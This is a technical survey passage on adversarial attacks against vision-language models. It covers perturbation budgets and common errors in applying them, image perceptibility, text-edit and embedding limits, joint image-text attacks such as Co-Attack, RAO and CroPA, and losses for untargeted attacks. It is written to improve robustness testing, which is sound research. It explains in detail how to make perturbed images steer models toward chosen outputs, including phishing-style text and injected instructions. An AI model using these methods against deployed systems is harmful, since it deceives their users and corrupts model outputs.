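Some of the most damaging mistakes are simple errors of scale. Zhao and colleagues write their limit as ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255, where others write 8/255, with values from 0 to 1. Code that loads images on the 0-to-1 scale and uses ε = 8 imposes no limit. The opposite error, using ε = 0.031 on the 0-to-255 scale, produces a perturbation that disappears when the image is saved. Readers can also misjudge the scale. Hu and colleagues' cap of 0.25 is about 64/255, though it looks small next to "8" or "16".

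A subtler mistake is to apply the limit after normalisation. CLIP's preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, about 0.269 for red, 0.261 for green and 0.276 for blue:

$$u_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Delta x_c = \sigma_c \, \Delta u_c$$

If the attack code limits the change in $u$ to 8/255, the pixels change by at most 2.1/255 to 2.2/255. The attacker then has about a quarter of the stated budget, and the model looks more robust than it is. To allow a change of 8/255 in pixels, the limits on the normalised red, green and blue channels must be about 30/255, 31/255 and 29/255. The valid range also changes, to about −1.8 to 2.1. Code that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 raises every red pixel value below 0.48 to 0.48 and lowers every one above 0.75 to 0.75, which damages the image before the attack begins.

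The limit can apply to the image before or after resizing. A user may upload a large photograph that the model's preprocessing shrinks to 336 × 336. A perturbation computed on the small version does not directly give the attacker a file to upload at the original size. Shrinking also weakens a perturbation computed on the large file, because it averages neighbouring pixels. If shrinking replaces each 2 × 2 block with its mean, and the four changes are independently +ε or −ε, the typical change drops to ε/2. The attack code should therefore treat resizing as the first layer of the model, compute gradients through it, and apply the limit to the file the attacker submits.

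Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so at ε = 1/255 each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down. An optimiser that works with fractional steps may find a perturbation that succeeds in memory but fails once the image is saved. Rounding can also break the limit when ε is not a whole number of steps. Hu and colleagues' cap of 0.25 is 63.75 steps, but the largest change in their attacked images is 64 steps (0.25098). The excess is trivial here, and rounding towards the original value avoids it.

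JPEG compression weakens an attack more than rounding brightness values does. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both on attacked images in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. Reducing the number of brightness levels lowered the average success rate over eight models from 43.3% to 42.0%, while JPEG compression lowered it to 29.4%. If the attacker's image will be uploaded to a website that recompresses it, the test should include that compression.

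Finally, the attacked image must contain valid pixel values. For an L∞ limit, one operation on each attacked value $x'_i$ enforces both this and ε:

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(x'_i, \; x_i - \varepsilon, \; 0), \; x_i + \varepsilon, \; 1\big)$$

A white pixel can only get darker, so a scanned page leaves the attacker less room than a photograph with the same ε.

Measuring the saved images catches most of these errors. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured theirs and found a maximum change of exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset. Without this check, a discrepancy is easy to miss. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* compares its own attack, SAGA, with four others under a stated limit of 16/255, or 0.063, but lists an average change per value of 0.203 for one of them, X-Transfer. An average cannot exceed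 the maximum, so either X-Transfer ran under a different limit or something moved or resized the images before the measurement. Either way, the X-Transfer row does not belong in a comparison at equal ε.

### The budgets in use

Attackers with access to the tested model's gradients usually work with smaller budgets than those who rely on transfer.

| L∞ limit | Largest L2 change at 224 × 224 | Examples |
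|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | Schlarmann and Hein (white-box) |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | Schlarmann and Hein (white-box) |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | Zhao and colleagues (transfer, then queries) |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | SAGA (transfer) |

*VEAttack* notes that black-box attacks often need heavy noise. A perturbation computed on a surrogate has to rely on features that both models share, whereas one computed with the target model's own gradients can exploit details of that model. Success rates from white-box tests at small budgets and transfer tests at large ones are therefore not comparable. If a white-box attack succeeds 50% of the time at ε = 1/255 and a transfer attack does so at 16/255, the attackers have different knowledge of the model, and the second may change each pixel value sixteen times as far. A tester should run both attacks at the same ε to measure how much the lack of access to the model lowers the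 success rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested ε values of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 brightness steps on UniDiffuser, which can generate text from images and images from text. Image quality kept falling as ε grew, but the output stopped getting closer to the target text, so they chose 8 as a compromise. That choice is reasonable for their attack, but the result does not show that a larger ε gives attackers no advantage in general, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one of the target scene. When results level off well short of full success, as they also do for some losses on the vision encoder, the loss or the solver may be limiting the attack.

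The useful range of ε also depends on the attack's goal. When Schlarmann and Hein raised the limit from 1/255 to 4/255, with no example images in the prompt, the success rate rose from 52% to 100% for "Please reset your password" and from 4% to 84% for the longer sentence about vaccination. Testing the longer sentence only at 1/255 would have missed nearly all of this vulnerability.

### Limits that differ between images and regions

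When a prompt contains several images, each can have its own limit. Schlarmann and Hein write $\varepsilon_q$ for the image the model has to describe and $\varepsilon_c$ for the example images before it, and set $\varepsilon_c = 0$ when the attacker cannot change the examples. For untargeted attacks at 1/255, changing the examples made little difference. The CIDEr score fell from 94.6 to 11.3 when only the main image could change, and to 11.1 when all could. Changing the examples helped more with the vaccination sentence, where attacks on the main image alone rarely worked, and raised the success rate from 4.3% to 23.2%.

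Attackers can also treat regions of one image differently while keeping the same limit everywhere. SAGA uses a limit of 16/255 for the whole image and varies only which regions it updates and when. It takes an attention map from an open model and updates the regions with the most attention first, then others. On the open model Qwen3.8 27B, this succeeded for 47% of images, against 45% with randomly chosen regions and 43% with the regions that received the least attention. The order of the updates mattered more than the choice of regions. With the same regions and the same number of updates, average success over four models was 49% in SAGA's order and between 40% and 43% in three other orders.

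SAGA's average change per value was also only 0.027, about 43% of the limit, compared with roughly 51% for the two strongest earlier attacks. The limits allowed all three attacks the same set of images, so a specification should record SAGA's schedule as part of the solver, not the limits.

Zhang and colleagues change the limit itself. They compute a map $M$ of how strongly each pixel relates to a caption of the image, and give each pixel its own cap:

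$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \varepsilon\Big(r + (1-r)\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\bar{M}}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average of the map and $r$ is the share of the budget divided equally among the pixels. The caps average to ε, which is 8/255 in the paper's main tests, but individual caps can be much higher. With $r = 0.2$ and $\bar{M} = 0.25$, a pixel with $M_{ij} = 1$ may change by 27/255 and a pixel with $M_{ij} = 0$ by only 1.6/255. The paper describes the perturbations as bounded by 8/255 in L∞, but that is only the average cap.

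Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*. Their caps fall with distance from the centre of the most relevant region and average 16/255.

Moving from equal caps to $r = 0.2$ raised the success of Zhang and colleagues' attack from 48.8% to 56.0% on LLaVA and from 31.2% to 37.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the gain may come from putting the changes in the right place, but uneven caps also allow a perturbation with a greater L2 length. If half the pixels may change by up to 16/255 and the rest not at all, the average cap is still 8/255, but the largest possible L2 length at 224 × 224 rises from 12.2 to 17.2. Shuffling the same caps at random over the image would separate the two effects.

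### Sparse changes

A sparse attack restricts which pixels may change at all. With a mask $m$ that is 1 where changes are allowed and 0 elsewhere, the set of allowed perturbations is:

$$S = \{\delta : \delta = m \odot \delta, \; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. Hu and colleagues' mask is an X that covers about 1.76% of the pixels at 224 × 224. Their detailed comparisons use 1,532 pixels at 384 × 384, which is 1.04%, so a percentage of pixels needs a resolution beside it just as an L2 length does.

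A change to only a few pixels can still be large by some measures. If all 1,532 pixels move by the full 0.25 in every channel, the L2 length of the change is about 17. An ordinary L∞ limit of 8/255 at this resolution allows an L2 length of up to about 21, so the two attackers can make changes of similar L2 size and differ mostly in how they may spread them over the image.

Requiring the changed pixels to form a fixed shape is also much stricter than limiting only their number. Hu and colleagues compared their X with the 1,532 pixels where the loss gradient was largest, using the same loss, cap and number of steps. On a CLIP model whose gradients the attacker could use, the X produced the chosen class for 83.4% of images, and the gradient-selected pixels did so for 94.4%. A model that withstood the X could still fail under a plain L0 limit of the same size.

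### Small norms and visible changes

A small norm does not guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible, because the norm does not depend on where the changes fall or what pattern they form. Many papers still call a perturbation imperceptible because its norm is small. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, chose 8/255 "to ensure that the adversarial perturbations are visually imperceptible".

Two common measures are designed to reflect human vision more closely. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network computes from the two images, and is 0 for identical ones. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both measures at three perturbation limits, and several of the attacks above have comparable figures.

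| Attacked images | L∞ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison | 8/255 (average for their own) | 0.037–0.062 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.89 |
| *RAID* | 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| SAGA | 16/255 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16/255 (average) | 0.18–0.21 | 0.71–0.73 |
| *RAID* | 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID* | 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
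| Hu and colleagues' X | 64/255 on 1% of pixels | 0.065 | 0.97 |

The image sets and sizes differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 clearly distorts the image more, even though both numbers are small. In *RAID*, LPIPS more than doubles. For comparison, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.006 after saving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 after cropping two pixels and resizing, slightly more than their attack produced. They describe their perturbation as small but visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

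These measures also have limits, and can give good scores to visibly altered images. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, an attack that writes a text instruction into the picture has by far the best scores (LPIPS of 0.015 to 0.037, SSIM of 0.98 or more). It scores well because it leaves most pixels unchanged, although a person could read the text. Among the other attacks in the table, Hu and colleagues' X has the best SSIM, yet GPT-4o rated the attacked images between 2.7 and 2.9 for naturalness, against 3.65 for the originals. An attack's rank can also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues' method ranks first of eight on SSIM and LPIPS but seventh on another measure, HaarPSI.

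Studies with people are more direct, but their results vary widely. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers mostly missed very small perturbations, noticed the majority at 4/255 or more, and noticed over 80% at 8/255. This casts some doubt on Schlarmann and Hein's description of perturbations up to 4/255 as hardly visible, though it supports that description at 1/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people who knew some images were altered identified only 42% of the attacked images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The two studies used different attacks and images, which may explain much of the gap.

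The 42% is also hard to interpret on its own. Half of the 50 images in that test were clean, and someone labelling them by coin toss would have flagged 50% of the attacked ones on average. The participants evidently preferred to answer "clean", so we also need to know how many clean images they flagged to judge how well they could tell the images apart. A tester who runs such a study should report both rates.

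In a second experiment, the same researchers showed ten people 40 images from four attacks, all with ε = 16/255, and asked each person to pick the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from another attack, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because every image was altered and each person had to pick half of them, these percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. The ranking shows that attacks with the same ε can differ in how visible their changes are. It is consistent with the sizes measured in the SAGA comparison, where AnyAttack used about 85% of its allowance and M-Attack, one of the two attacks people picked least often, used about 51%.

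An untargeted test assumes that the reference answer is still correct for the attacked image, but even a modest budget can break this assumption. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 after which both the classifier and a human audience choosing from a short list of classes labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If people also see a mountain, the test should not count the answer "mountain" as a mistake. Asking people the same question as the model about a sample of the successfully attacked images would show how often this happens.

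## Limiting the change to the text, or to both inputs

A pixel norm has no direct counterpart for text, because tokens are entries in a vocabulary and do not lie on a scale. Entries 100 and 101 may be "the" and "zebra". *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a study of provable defences for text classifiers, lists this lack of a numerical distance among the main obstacles to measuring an attack on text.

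A small edit can also change the meaning of the text. Swapping one word turns "Is the dog on the sofa?" into "Is the dog under the sofa?", and a model that changes its answer from "yes" to "no" is right. An untargeted test that kept the old reference answer would count this as a successful attack. A limit on text therefore has to keep the change small and the reference answer correct.

### Four ways to limit a text

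Write $p'$ for the altered prompt. Researchers use four limits, alone or in combination.

| Limit | Allowed prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | $p'$ differs from $p$ by at most $k$ edits | One edit can reverse the meaning |
| Sentence similarity | $\cos(s(p), s(p')) \ge \tau$, where $s$ is a sentence encoder | The encoder can misjudge meaning |
| Added tokens | $p$ plus $m$ tokens of the attacker's choice | The added tokens can be an instruction |
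| Embedding distance | Word embeddings within an L2 distance $\varepsilon_p$ of the originals | Most allowed points match no text |

A limit on text edits has to specify which kinds of edit it allows. *Text-CRS* covers synonym substitution, word insertion, word deletion and reordering, which do very different amounts of damage. For text classifiers, it cites an average accuracy loss of 15.4% from reordering words with BERT, and reports a loss of 51.78% for an attack that deletes words. Deletion also removes information that a person would need, so part of that loss may not reflect a weakness in the model. For this reason, most attacks on vision-language models only swap words, and take the replacements from a list of near-synonyms.

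A similarity threshold can rule out swaps that change the meaning, but only if the encoder gives them low similarity scores. Ordinary word vectors often put opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together, because they appear in similar sentences. An attacker who searches thousands of candidates will tend to find swaps that change the meaning but still pass the threshold, so people should still check a sample of the successful prompts.

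Adding tokens leaves the original question intact, but the attacker can use a few of them to write "Answer no." A model that obeys has followed an instruction, which is a different failure from misreading the picture. The test's success criterion should specify whether this counts as a successful attack.

### Points that match no text

The limit on embedding distance looks most like a pixel norm. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, its word embedding. Let $e(p)$ be the list of these vectors for the prompt. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to them directly:

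$$\|\eta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_p, \qquad \text{the model receives } e(p) + \eta$$

This gives the attacker gradients and a continuous space to search. A table for 50,000 tokens contains only 50,000 points in a space that often has thousands of dimensions, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a token. Someone typing a prompt can reach only the points in the table. If $\varepsilon_p$ is smaller than the distance from each token of the prompt to its nearest neighbour in the table, the ball contains no other prompt of the same length.

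Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tested whether the text perturbations from their attack survive conversion from embeddings back to tokens. They replaced each perturbed embedding with the closest token by cosine similarity and got the original token every time. The conversion therefore removed the whole perturbation, whereas much of an image perturbation can survive when the image is saved.

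A limit on changes to word embeddings applies to an attacker who can insert vectors into the model, normally someone who runs it. The limit should also be stated with the model's name, because models store word embeddings at different scales, and a distance of 0.5 can be large in one model and small in another.

### Counting the possible edits

For a prompt of $n$ words with $c$ candidates per word, the number of ways to swap exactly $k$ words is:

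$$\binom{n}{k} c^k$$

A ten-word prompt with 50 candidate replacements per word has 10 × 50 = 500 possible single swaps, 45 × 2,500 = 112,500 double swaps, and 15 million triple swaps. If all ten words may change, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ altered prompts.

A tester can try all 500 single swaps. If none succeeds, no attack within that budget can succeed on that image and prompt. Trying every double swap on 1,000 image–prompt pairs would already take 112.5 million runs of the model. Image budgets can't be checked exhaustively, because even at 1/255, the number of allowed versions of a 224 × 224 image has about 71,800 digits.

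Many attacks save time by ranking the words first. They remove each word in turn, find which removal changes the output most, and try replacements only for that word. In the example this takes about 60 runs instead of 500. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* that this can miss the best swap, because a less important word may have a more damaging replacement, and their attack tries every position.

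### Changing both inputs

An attacker who can change both inputs solves one problem with two limits:

$$\max_{\delta_x,\, \delta_p} \; L(x + \delta_x, \; p \oplus \delta_p; \; y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_x, \quad d(p, \, p \oplus \delta_p) \le k$$

where $d$ counts edits. The limits stay separate because nobody has an exchange rate between brightness steps and words. The threat model also has to give the attacker both inputs, as with a seller who uploads a photograph together with its description.

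The best joint attack is at least as strong as the best attack on one input, since the attacker can leave the other input unchanged. If a joint attack does worse than an attack on one input, the solver has failed to find the best joint attack.

In early work, Zhang, Yi and Sang (*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, 2022) found that separate attacks on image and text can cancel out, an effect they call "1+1<1". If a word swap and an image perturbation push CLIP's two embeddings in the same direction, the embeddings stay close and CLIP still matches the image to the text.

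Their method, Co-Attack, allows 2/255 on the image and one replaced token in the text. Text has no gradient, so it chooses the altered text $p'$ first and then runs PGD on the image. For CLIP the image step is:

$$\max_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le 2/255} \; D\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x), \varphi(x)\big) + \alpha \, D\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x), \psi(p')\big)$$

$D$ measures how different two embeddings are, and $\alpha$ is 3. The first term moves the image embedding away from its original value, and the second moves it away from the embedding of the altered text. The solution is still approximate, because the attack picks the word before computing the image perturbation.

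The figures that Zhang, Yi and Sang call success rates seem to be percentage points of accuracy lost. In one search test, Co-Attack's figure rises from 32.3 when the correct picture must come first to 64.7 when it need only be in the top ten. A success rate over the same searches could not rise, because pushing a picture out of the top ten also pushes it out of first place. On this reading, when CLIP had to find the caption for a photograph from the Flickr30K collection, changing one word lowered its accuracy by 19.6 points and changing the image lowered it by 56.2. Separate changes to both lowered it by 64.0 points, and Co-Attack lowered it by 73.8.

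The clearest case of image and text changes cancelling each other comes from visual entailment, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. On ALBEF, a model that merges the image and text embeddings in a further network, an image-only attack scored 77.3 and an uncoordinated attack on both inputs scored 70.6. Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, scored 79.3, so changing a word as well added only two points to the image-only score. Some of the successful attacks may not have caused errors. If a swap turns "a man is resting" into "a man is sleeping", the sentence may no longer follow from the picture, and the model would then be right to change its answer.

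### From one pair to sets

A photograph usually has several correct captions, and an attack that breaks the match with one may leave the others intact. The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) of 2023 therefore lowers the similarity to a whole set of altered captions $p'_j$, and does so for several rescaled copies $a(x + \delta_x)$ of the image:

$$\min_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_x} \; \sum_{a} \sum_{j} \cos\big(\varphi(a(x+\delta_x)), \, \psi(p'_j)\big)$$

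The copies make it harder for the perturbation to rely on fine details that only the surrogate model picks up, so it should transfer better.

Shen and colleagues compared this line of attacks under Co-Attack's limits of 2/255 for the image and one word for the text. They computed the perturbations on one version of CLIP and tested them on three other models. The average success rate was 23.3% for Co-Attack and 29.4% for SGA. Later attacks reached 26.1% to 47.8%, and their own method, RAO, reached 56.2%.

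RAO chooses the word by comparing each candidate text with the whole image and with five overlapping crops, then taking the text with the lowest combined similarity. It then perturbs the image to make it less similar to the matching captions and more similar to altered captions of other images. At each step, the solver also mixes gradients from earlier steps into ten new directions and uses those that improve the objective. This is the "reorienting" in the paper's title.

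The mixed gradients contributed less than the title suggests, and less than the randomly altered copies of the image, an idea similar to SGA's. With the image attack alone, the attack's success rate on caption retrieval against the model TCL was 13.9%. It fell to 11.6% without the mixed gradients, and to 5.3% when the researchers also removed the copies.

### An image norm with an embedding norm

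Fang, Fang and Wang, in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, replace the word count with an embedding limit. They look for one image perturbation and one prompt perturbation that produce a target text across many images and prompts:

$$\min_{\delta_x,\, \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,p}\big[ L(x+\delta_x, \; e(p)+\eta; \; \hat{y}) + \lambda R \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_x, \;\; \|\eta\|_2 \le 0.5$$

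The paper gives $\varepsilon_x$ as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, so nobody can repeat the test from the description alone.

The term $R$ is the squared product of the image and text gradients. Fang and colleagues include it to align the two gradients, but minimising a squared product drives it towards zero, which makes the gradients perpendicular. The gradients also have different numbers of entries, so their product is undefined without some further step. The joint optimisation may well help, but the formula does not show why.

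They describe an attacker who can only query the model and cannot see its probabilities. Yet the loss is the negative logarithm of the target text's probability, and the attack adds vectors to the word embeddings. An attacker who types prompts and reads replies could not compute that loss or change the embeddings. They also report success rates of 38% to 50% on three commercial models, using examples computed on LLaVA. Such services accept typed text, so the prompt perturbation could not have been entered unchanged.

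### What the second input adds

The three papers report attacks on one input and on both, though with different measures.

| Test | Measure | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yi and Sang: CLIP, white-box, finding captions | Accuracy points lost | 19.6 | 56.2 | 64.0 separately, 73.8 with Co-Attack |
| Zhang, Yi and Sang: CLIP, white-box, finding images | Accuracy points lost | 20.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 separately, 58.1 with Co-Attack |
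| Shen and colleagues: CLIP to TCL, finding captions | Success rate | 20.1% | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| Shen and colleagues: CLIP to TCL, finding images | Success rate | 40.4% | 18.7% | 53.0% |
| Fang and colleagues: LLaVA | Similarity to target (0.424 without attack) | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.793 without joint optimisation, 0.872 with it |

Attacking both inputs always worked best here, but part of this gain would appear even if the two attacks did not interact. If two independent attacks have success rates $a$ and $b$, at least one succeeds at a rate of $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. For RAO, this formula predicts 31.2% for captions and 51.5% for images, while the measured rates are 33.8% and 53.0%. Nearly all the benefit of the joint attack therefore seems to come from having two chances to succeed.

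Transfer also reverses the ranking of the single-input attacks. With gradients through the tested model, the image perturbation did two to three times as much damage as the word swap, but after transfer to another model, the word swap did more. A plausible reason is that a swapped word changes the text for every model, whereas the effect of a 2/255 image perturbation depends on details of the network used to compute it. A tester who wants to know which input needs protecting therefore needs both kinds of test.

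### A prompt that works against the image

CroPA, the attack in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, also perturbs both inputs during optimisation, but for the opposite purpose. The attacker wants an image that produces the target text whatever the user asks. The obvious method is to average the loss over several prompts. CroPA also makes each prompt $p_i$ as resistant as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta_x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_x} \; \max_{\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(x+\delta_x, \; e(p_i)+\eta_i; \; \hat{y})$$

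In CroPA, the image perturbation lowers the loss on the target while the prompt perturbations raise it. The attacker then discards the prompt perturbations and submits only the perturbed image, with ordinary prompts. The structure resembles Mądry's training formula, with the image in place of the model's weights. The perturbed prompt embeddings don't need to match any text, since nobody has to type them. In a specification, CroPA is an image-only attack with a text budget of zero.

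Luo and colleagues state no limit for the inner maximum, and they clip the image perturbation but not the prompt perturbations. Each update moves every entry of $\eta_i$ by a fixed step, so $m$ updates can move an entry by at most $m$ steps. The step size and the number of updates therefore limit the prompt perturbations as a budget would. In a variant that updates image and prompt equally often, a step of 0.01 stopped the optimisation from converging, and 0.001 gave the highest success rate. Smaller steps ended with a lower loss because they weaken the prompt perturbations that the image is optimised against, but the resulting image works with fewer prompts.

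Luo and colleagues tested the method on OpenFlamingo with an image limit of 16/255 and the target "unknown", and counted only exact matches.

| Prompts used in the optimisation | Ordinary prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% |

Adding more ordinary prompts did not close the gap, and the success rate was 57% with 50 of them. The gain depended heavily on the task. With ten prompts, success rose from 67% to 92% on general questions about the image, but only from 31% to 34% on requests for a caption. Success also depended on the target text, with an overall rate of 55% for "not sure" and 87% for "metaphor".

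*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed that CroPA beats the simpler methods. It also found that CroPA's success depends strongly on the starting perturbation, so a failed attack from one starting point is weak evidence that a model is safe. Attacking 50 images took more than six hours on a 48 GB graphics card.

Fang and colleagues report a success rate of 89% on OpenFlamingo, against 83% for CroPA. Their paper describes the prompt perturbation both as used only in training and as part of the final attack. If the test included it, their attacker could change the text and CroPA's could not, so the two rates would measure different things.

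### Are models more sensitive to images than to words?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* that they are, because image inputs are continuous and text is not, and support this with an experiment and a mathematical result.

The experiment measured how much the probabilities of the output tokens changed when random noise was added to images and when words in prompts were replaced with synonyms. The noise changed them more. But this result depends on the amount of noise and the number of words replaced, and more noise or fewer replacements would widen the gap. Synonyms are also chosen to preserve meaning, so they may change the output less. And random changes show average sensitivity, while an attacker looks for the worst case, which can be very different from the average for either input.

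The mathematical result uses certified radii. Suppose one runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common output. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that output and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. If $p_A$ is well above $p_B$, one can prove that no change smaller than some radius alters the most common output. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the image, the radius is:

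$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For synonym swaps, Wang and colleagues take a radius from *Text-CRS*, where the noise replaces words with synonyms at random and a smaller ω means more noise:

$$R_{\text{text}} = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}, \; -\frac{1}{\omega}\log(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

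Their corollary is that $R_{\text{image}} < R_{\text{text}}$, so that a smaller change should be enough to alter the output through the image.

The two radii have different units, though. The image radius is a length in pixel values. The text radius counts steps down a list of synonyms ordered by similarity, so replacing a word with its nearest synonym counts as 1 and replacing it with its fourth-nearest counts as 4. Wang and colleagues compare the two as L1 radii, but this does not put them on the same scale.

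If $p_A$ = 0.8 and $p_B$ = 0.2, the image radius is 0.84σ and the text radius is 0.92/ω. With σ = 0.25 and ω = 1, these are 0.21 and 0.92, as the corollary predicts. Measuring the same pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 leaves the noise unchanged but raises σ to 63.75 and the image radius to about 54, far above the text radius. A text radius of 0.92 doesn't cover even one swap, since the smallest swap has size 1.

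The proof avoids this problem by assuming perturbations of the "same level", without a rule for deciding when pixel noise and synonym noise are at the same level. It has other gaps:

- It assumes that $p_A$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and $p_B$ between 0.1 and 0.4, but then lets $p_A$ approach 1 and $p_B$ approach 0. At $p_B$ = 0.1, its bound on the ratio of image radius to text radius is 1.86σω, which is below 1 only if σω is less than 0.54.
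- It assumes that the encoder stretches a change by at most a factor $L_T$, with $L_T \ge 1$, and concludes that the change in the embedding is generally larger than the change in the pixels. An upper limit does not imply this. With $L_T$ = 5, a pixel change of length 1 could move the embedding by 5, by 0.1 or not at all.

More fundamentally, the proof uses the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ for both inputs, although these probabilities are the only part of the formulas that depends on the model. A model that was very sensitive to images would have a low $p_A$ under image noise and a high one under synonym noise, and the formulas would reflect the difference. With the probabilities set equal, the corollary compares only the two kinds of noise, so its result would be the same for any model. Even a valid comparison would apply to the majority vote over noisy copies, and people don't normally run these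 models that way.

The claim may still be true for some attackers. Wang and colleagues made four open models produce chosen sentences about 90% of the time by changing only the image, which shows how much control the image gives an attacker who has access to the model's gradients. But they did not run a text attack with the same goal, and the transfer results of Shen and colleagues suggest the opposite.

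A fair comparison needs text and image changes that are equally difficult for the attacker. If the attacker is a third party who must stay unnoticed, a tester could measure how often people notice each image budget and each number of word swaps, then compare failure rates at budgets that people notice equally often. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their word changes are easier to notice than their image changes, so a budget of one word and 2/255 probably favours the text attack.

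## Losses for untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack tries to make the model's answer wrong, but a right-or-wrong score provides no gradient, so the attack has to raise a loss instead. The choice of loss strongly affects how well the attack works. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5, changing only the loss lowered the attacked model's caption score from 46.9 to 10.8.

### Pushing away from one reference answer

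The most direct loss is the negative log-likelihood of a reference answer, $L(x+\delta_x, p; y)$, which Schlarmann and Hein maximised over the perturbation. At each position $t$, the attack code gives the model the earlier words of the reference, $y_{<t}$, rather than its own output, so all $T$ terms come from a single run of the model. Schlarmann and Hein used one human caption or answer per image as the reference, and in VizWiz they avoided "unanswerable" unless more than half of the annotators had given it.

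In 2023 this was enough to break OpenFlamingo. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions, its CIDEr score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and 1.7 at 4/255, as mentioned earlier. At the same budgets, its score on Flickr30k fell from 59.6 to 7.5 and 1.2, and its accuracy on the question benchmark OK-VQA fell from 34.7% to 1.9% and 1.1%. The attacker does not control which wrong answer appears. At 1/255, OpenFlamingo captioned a picture of giraffes in a zoo "A girl surfing in the sand".

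The main weakness of this loss is that it rules out only one exact wording. In the "red bus" example, suppose the attack lowers the probability of "red" from 0.8 to 0.01 and raises that of "scarlet" from 0.1 to 0.85. The loss rises steeply, but the model writes "scarlet bus", which is correct.

### Several references, and wrong answers as targets

Adding up the losses for several references does not solve the problem. Let the references be "red bus" and "scarlet bus", with a probability of 0.5 for "bus" after either word. Before the attack the two captions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05, and afterwards 0.005 and 0.425. The sum of their losses rises from 3.91 to 6.15, although the model is almost as likely as before to write one of them. A loss based on their total probability avoids this:

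$$L_{\text{set}} = -\log \sum_{j} P(y_j \mid x+\delta_x, \; p)$$

In the example, the loss rises only from 0.80 to 0.84, so the solver has to search for a change that makes both captions unlikely. The loss still does not account for correct captions that are not on the list.

Schlarmann and colleagues kept the single-reference loss but attacked each COCO image several times, using each of its five human captions in turn. They computed the CIDEr score of the model's output after every run and stopped attacking an image only once its score dropped below 10, so a run that ended in a correct paraphrase did not end the attack. For the remaining images, they did a final run at higher numerical precision, starting from the most damaging perturbation found so far.

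They compared this sequence with the 2023 attack on 200 images, using OpenFlamingo at 2/255. With the original CLIP encoder, the CIDEr score was 5.7 under the older attack and 1.3 under the newer one, so either would have led a tester to the same conclusion. They also tested FARE, an encoder they had trained on adversarial images so that small perturbations move its embeddings less. With FARE, the model scored about 74 without an attack, 67.9 under the older attack and 30.4 under the newer one, so the older, single-reference attack made it look almost immune. The two attacks also differ in precision and in how they allocate solver steps, so the extra references may not explain the whole gap.

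For question answering, Schlarmann and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against each of the five most common human answers, then targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and "Word". Few questions have either as a correct answer, so a model that gives one will nearly always score zero. An untargeted attack on "bird" may only move the model to "a small bird", but a successful attack towards "Word" produces a wrong answer. In principle, the best untargeted perturbation does at least as much damage as any targeted one, but solvers rarely find it, and a fixed target can lead them to perturbations they would otherwise miss. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, they used only "Maybe" because it was enough.

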